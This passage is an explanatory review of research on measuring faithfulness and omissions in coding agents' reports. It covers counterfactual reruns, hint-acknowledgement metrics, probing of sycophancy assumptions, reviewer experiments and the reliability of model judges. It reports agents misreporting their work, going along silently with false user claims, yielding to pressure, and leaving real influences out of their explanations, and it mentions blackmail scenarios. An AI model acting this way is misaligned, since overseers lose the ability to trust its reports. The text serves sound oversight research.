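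*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a better way to decide which omissions matter. It compares the instruction a reader would give next from the report alone with the one they would give if they also knew the missing fact. The omission matters if the instruction would change. For example, a reader might respond differently on learning that callers now receive a job number, but probably not on learning that the agent read forty files it didn't report.

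### Why no plan has a complete list of assumptions

The code determines the denominator of the coverage formula for libraries, but someone has to choose it for assumptions. "Every caller can collect the file later" could be one assumption or four: that every caller is a person, has an email address, reads the email within seven days and can open a link. If a plan states the other two important assumptions but omits this one, its coverage is 67% (two of three) if this counts as one assumption and 33% (two of six) if it counts as four.

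Even a partial list of an agent's assumptions would be long. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 400 runs in which four open models attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They used a language model to extract every checkable claim about the task, such as what a function returns or what the user requires, from the agents' written reasoning, and found 191 claims per run.

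At least 9.6% of the claims were false. Most of the false claims did no harm, because the agent found its mistake or the code didn't rely on the claim, and 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one false claim. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect in the code. Listing every belief behind a plan would make it unreadable, and even a list of only the false beliefs would consist mostly of harmless errors.

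One of the harmful claims was clearly an assumption. An agent had to reserve certain tags on a web forum for privileged users. In its reasoning it wrote, "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." The forum's software converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The agent could have checked this in the repository, or at least mentioned its assumption.

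Even a list of all 191 claims would be incomplete. In 61 of the 188 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some defects were in edits that the agent's reasoning never discussed.

Researchers could estimate how many assumptions a reference list is missing with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one expert finds 12 important assumptions in a plan, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The experts have found 16 between them, so about four are missing. But the method assumes that the experts search independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. The estimate leaves out any assumption that neither expert could find, such as one about a partner's script they have never heard of.

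### When the user supplies the false assumption

If the export ticket lists the website as the only source of export requests, but a file in the repository documents the partner's script, the agent should point out the contradiction. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested this in September 2026 with experiments that put many models in identical situations. The coding experiment cost about two dollars per combination of model and software.

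Each agent received a small repository and a one-line instruction. Parikh then compared what the agent had changed with what it had told the user. In two of the six scenarios, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Each scenario ran three times, so there were six replies for each of the 14 combinations. These are the ones for which Parikh gives results:

| Agent | Went along without mentioning the contradiction |
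|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 6 |
| Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3, each in OpenCode | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode | 6 of 6 |
| Codex | 6 of 6 |

The split between none and six is unlikely to be chance, but six replies from two scenarios are too few to establish a rate. An agent that goes along silently 39% of the time would produce six good replies in a row about one time in twenty. The difference between Gemini's two results could easily be chance, although Parikh takes it as a sign that the surrounding software affects behaviour. Parikh scored the replies with counts and fixed lists of phrases, which could miss an objection worded unusually.

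In another of Parikh's experiments, wording strongly affected how 45 models judged everyday choices such as a cat's name. Adding "right?" to a statement changed how often a model agreed by between +32 and −32 percentage points, and the newer models tended to resist it. Adding "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. The models gave one-word answers with reasoning switched off, so the results may not carry over to coding. Still, a test of false claims should include users who sound unsure, since people filing real tickets are at least as likely to write "I think it's the database" as to insist on it.

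*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* starts from real conversations in which a user challenged a claim in the agent's report and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. Such cases are easy to recognise, but they leave out every false claim that nobody challenged. Leth's experience of Claude Code abandoning correct positions under pressure also suggests that some admissions are wrong, so they have to be checked against the log.

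### The counterfactual test

Researchers can test whether an assumption determined the plan by changing the relevant fact and running the agent again. For example, if the agent stated that it assumed the database query causes the timeout, they can give the timeout a different cause and check whether the plan changes.

1. Save everything the agent started from, including the repository, the ticket, the instructions and the model version.
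2. Run the agent ten times without changing anything, and count the plans that move exports to the background.
3. Edit the code and the timing records so that the upload is the slow step. Leave everything else alone.
4. Run the agent ten more times and count again.
5. Check that the agent read the edited material. An agent that never looked can't have responded to it.

The effect of the fact is

P(background export | original fact) − P(background export | changed fact)

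If nine of the first ten plans use the background and two of the second ten do, the effect is 0.7 and the assumption mattered. If the counts are nine and eight, the plan rested on something else, whatever the agent stated. The unchanged runs are needed because agents vary from one attempt to the next.

The test has to cover facts that the plan doesn't mention. Suppose the company's code already processes invoices in the background, and the agent may have copied that design in its export plans. The researchers rewrite the invoice code so that it replies directly. If the export plans change too, this suggests they depended on the invoice code, so the researchers check whether the plans mention invoices.

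| | The plan mentions the fact | The plan doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the fact changes the plan | Faithful disclosure | Undisclosed influence |
| Changing the fact leaves the plan alone | Decoration | Rightly left out |

The bottom row can be misleading if the thirty-second limit and the invoice example are each enough to produce a background job. Changing either one alone then has no effect, so both look irrelevant. The researchers would have to change both at once to see their effect.

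Editing the partner's script would do nothing, because the agent never sees it. Telling the agent about the script would test whether it respects a known constraint, but not whether it had considered callers at all.

### Editing the facts or the reasoning

Rerunning an agent accurately is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should run the altered history instead of inferring its effect from a transcript, and should measure how well the restored state reproduces the original run. They found that several existing methods rerun agents from saved states, but that none reports this measurement. In one of their own checks, all 24 cases agreed with the live run once they restored the position in the random number stream.

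*Project Ariadne* (2026) edits the agent's reasoning instead of the facts. It replaces one step with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue from there and compares the final answers. An unchanged answer suggests that the original step didn't influence it. But in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten replacement sentences had almost no effect, and that the model often ignored or overwrote them. Replacements that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. An unchanged answer after a handwritten edit may therefore show only that the sentence didn't fit the model's reasoning, which is a good reason to edit files and records instead.

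Wang and colleagues ran the nearest completed experiment for coding agents, using replays to link false claims to defects. They returned each failed run to the moment before the agent submitted its code, sent a message correcting one false claim, and asked the agent to revise. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%), usually with a small edit. Only 21 of those replays solved the whole task, because other defects remained. The claims clearly mattered, but pointing out an error also encourages the agent to change something. A control message correcting a harmless false claim would show how much of the effect comes from pointing out any error at all.

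In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) ran both halves of the counterfactual test, but on business decisions. Four models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product such as a fraud detector. Tafveez changed one feature of the situation, asked again, and recorded whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentioned that feature. The ranges cover all four models except in the last row.

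| Change | Decisions that changed | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report replaces scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| A problem becomes more likely (Claude Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

The models' explanations often left out how the evidence was presented, even though this changed many decisions. Sonnet's explanations almost always cited a probability that seldom changed its decision. Tafveez chose cases where each change could plausibly matter, so the percentages don't describe decisions in general. Numbers are also easier to mention than presentation, so an agent explaining its plan would be more likely to cite the thirty-second limit than the fact that it happened to open the invoice code first.

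### Whether stated reasoning names what influenced it

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from simpler tests, like the one Turpin and colleagues used, which measure how often a model acknowledges a misleading hint it followed. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it followed 39% of the time.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from 12 open models and found that faithfulness figures depend heavily on who or what does the checking.

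| Method | All hints acknowledged | Hints that appeal to a person's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A search for set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| The same search, then a vote of three models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while the Sonnet judge was supposed to decide whether the model treated the hint as a reason. The search would count "The ticket's author suggests a background job," but the judge was supposed to look for a statement like "I chose a background job because the author suggested it." Changing the method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method and seventh under the Sonnet judge.

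For DeepSeek-R1, the combined method gave 94.8% and the Sonnet judge 74.8%. Young used different prompts and another version of the model, so neither result refutes the earlier 39%. But it would be rash to quote any of the three figures as the rate at which models disclose their reasons.

An accurate explanation can also leave a reviewer badly informed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work that distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model may acknowledge the hint that researchers planted but omit other factors that mattered just as much. For example, the export agent could truthfully name the thirty-second limit but never mention the invoice code.

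### Reading assumptions from inside a model

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models for their assumptions and then looked for matching patterns in the models' internal activity. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users excessively, in conversation rather than coding. They suspected that it comes partly from mistaken assumptions about what users want.

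Two prompts elicited the assumptions. With the open-ended prompt, the model listed the three most likely descriptions of the user, each with a probability. With the structured prompt, it gave scores between 0 and 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user wants emotional support, information or validation. For posts from people asking for personal advice or whether they had behaved badly, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended answers.

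People agreed only moderately with these assumptions. When annotators compared a model's first, fifth and tenth choices of description, they preferred the first more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The preference was clearly above chance only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

The next step was to train linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a score from a model's internal activity. While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Let h̄ be the average of these lists at one layer. The probe predicts the score as

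ŷ = v · h̄ + b

where training sets the direction v and the constant b. The probes explained on average 64% of the variation in scores for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and 50% for one with 8 billion. When Cheng and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to assume, or not to assume, that the user wanted emotional support, the corresponding prediction moved as expected. The same kind of sentence worked for all but two of the 63 probes.

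They then used the probes to steer the model. As it wrote a reply, they added a multiple of the direction to its internal activity:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support generally made replies more validating, and strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less so. Contrary to prediction, models steered to assume the user wanted objectivity became vaguer, perhaps because a direct answer sounds like an opinion.

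Steering the assumptions lowered an automatic measure of reply quality by at most about 10%, while steering sycophancy directly lowered it by more than half in the worst case. Steering the assumptions had little effect on whether models corrected factual errors or false beliefs about cancer, possibly because changing an assumption doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the models' assumptions may come from learning largely from conversations between people, where expectations are different. People expected emotional support or reassurance less often when they imagined asking an AI a question than when they imagined one person asking another. For messages that hinted at a wish for validation, the figures were 58% and 94%.

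Changing the internal pattern changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a list of stated assumptions alone. Cheng and colleagues add that a probe may pick up features of the language that merely accompany an assumption. To try the method on the export ticket, researchers could train a probe for "the callers are people using a browser", reduce that value, and see whether the agent keeps the file in the reply. They would need an open model and an assumption chosen in advance.

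A side result was that asking a model for its assumptions sometimes made its next reply more sycophantic. Asking a coding agent to list its assumptions may likewise change its plan, so researchers should compare plans written with and without that instruction before treating the list as a description of what the agent would have done anyway.

### What reviewers catch

No published study appears to have measured how often disclosure helps a reviewer catch a mismatch in a coding plan. Waypoint's study, for instance, planted no false assumptions. The experiment would look something like this:

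- **Reviewers:** developers who have worked on a practice project for long enough to learn its habits. For each plan, half of them have also met the relevant fact in passing, perhaps in an email a few days earlier.
- **Plans:** twelve, of which six contain a planted mismatch and six are sound.
- **Versions:** one without stated assumptions, one with them, and one with an equal amount of other accurate text. The third version shows whether any benefit comes simply from spending longer on the plan.
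- **Measures:** the share of mismatches caught, the share of sound plans that reviewers wrongly object to, and the time taken. A catch counts only if the reviewer names the conflict.

False alarms are essential. Suppose disclosure raises the catch rate from 30% to 60%. This looks excellent, but reviewers may just have become more suspicious of everything. Psychologists separate the two with

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

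where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If false alarms rise from 10% to 15%, d′ rises from 0.76 to 1.29, so the reviewers have become better at telling good plans from bad. If false alarms rise to 30%, d′ is 0.78, almost exactly where it started.

Reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 60% would take about 42 independent judgements per version. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 356, and more if each reviewer judges several plans.

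The closest study is about scientific papers. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a paper about an AI system's research and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the system's records and an "audit agent" that could search them and answer questions.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
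| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is striking, even with only four people in each group. The unmatched reports aren't necessarily false alarms, since the paper may have contained errors that nobody planted. The study also tested an interactive assistant instead of a written list, and every planted error conflicted with something in the code or the logs. By contrast, searching the export repository would not turn up the partner's script. So for errors an agent can trace, a reviewer may gain more from a tool that answers questions than from a longer plan.

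Researchers should also record how confident the reviewers are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface for finding agents' errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

An experiment with prepared lists would measure only the last of three steps, whether readers notice the mismatches that are stated. Suppose an agent states 70% of its mismatches, somebody who knows the missing fact reads half of those plans, and such readers notice 60% of the stated mismatches. Disclosure then catches 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21% of mismatches. Doubling the share of plans that reach the right reader would raise this to 42%, while getting the agent to state every mismatch would raise it to only 30%.

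### Errors of judges and annotators

All these measurements require judging whether a statement matches a planted constraint or whether an explanation mentions an influence. The judge is usually a model, and it can be badly wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-checked 99 verdicts from a model that decided whether the log supported an agent's claims.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
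|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person rejected. The two agreed on 55 of 99, or 56%, but some agreement is inevitable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce 45% agreement, so κ is about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly drew no conclusions from those verdicts. Researchers can correct a judge's totals if they know its error rates, but with a judge this weak, the correction would multiply any error in the observed total by about 4.6.

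A judge detects false claims much better when it can easily find the evidence. Queen and colleagues had models look for 25 falsified claims among 50. The best model's F1 was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's organised records and 0.268 with only the report. A judge that sees a plan but not the repository is in the same position as a model with only the report.

Disagreement between human annotators limits how well a model judge can score. In Tafveez's study, two people sorted the explanations by type and agreed on 82% of those given after an inspection. The model judge agreed with one of them 81% of the time and with the other 68%, so the result of a test with a single annotator would have depended on which one was chosen.

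People agree more closely on narrow questions. Two of Wang and colleagues' annotators reached a κ of 0.88 on which claims were false, and a later manual check confirmed 86.3% of the claims that the model judge had flagged as false. In another of Parikh's experiments, on how models respond to social pressure, κ between the model judges and a person was between 0.80 and 0.87 for most of the categories the findings relied on, but 0.54 for one, so it makes sense to report agreement for each category separately.

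High agreement between annotators doesn't show that a list of assumptions is complete. Wu reports a κ of 0.85 between two developers for AssumptionMiner, but they were sorting assumptions already on the list into six categories. To judge completeness, at least one annotator has to know relevant facts that the agent didn't. Otherwise, two annotators who have never heard of the partner's script could agree perfectly that the export plan's list is complete.
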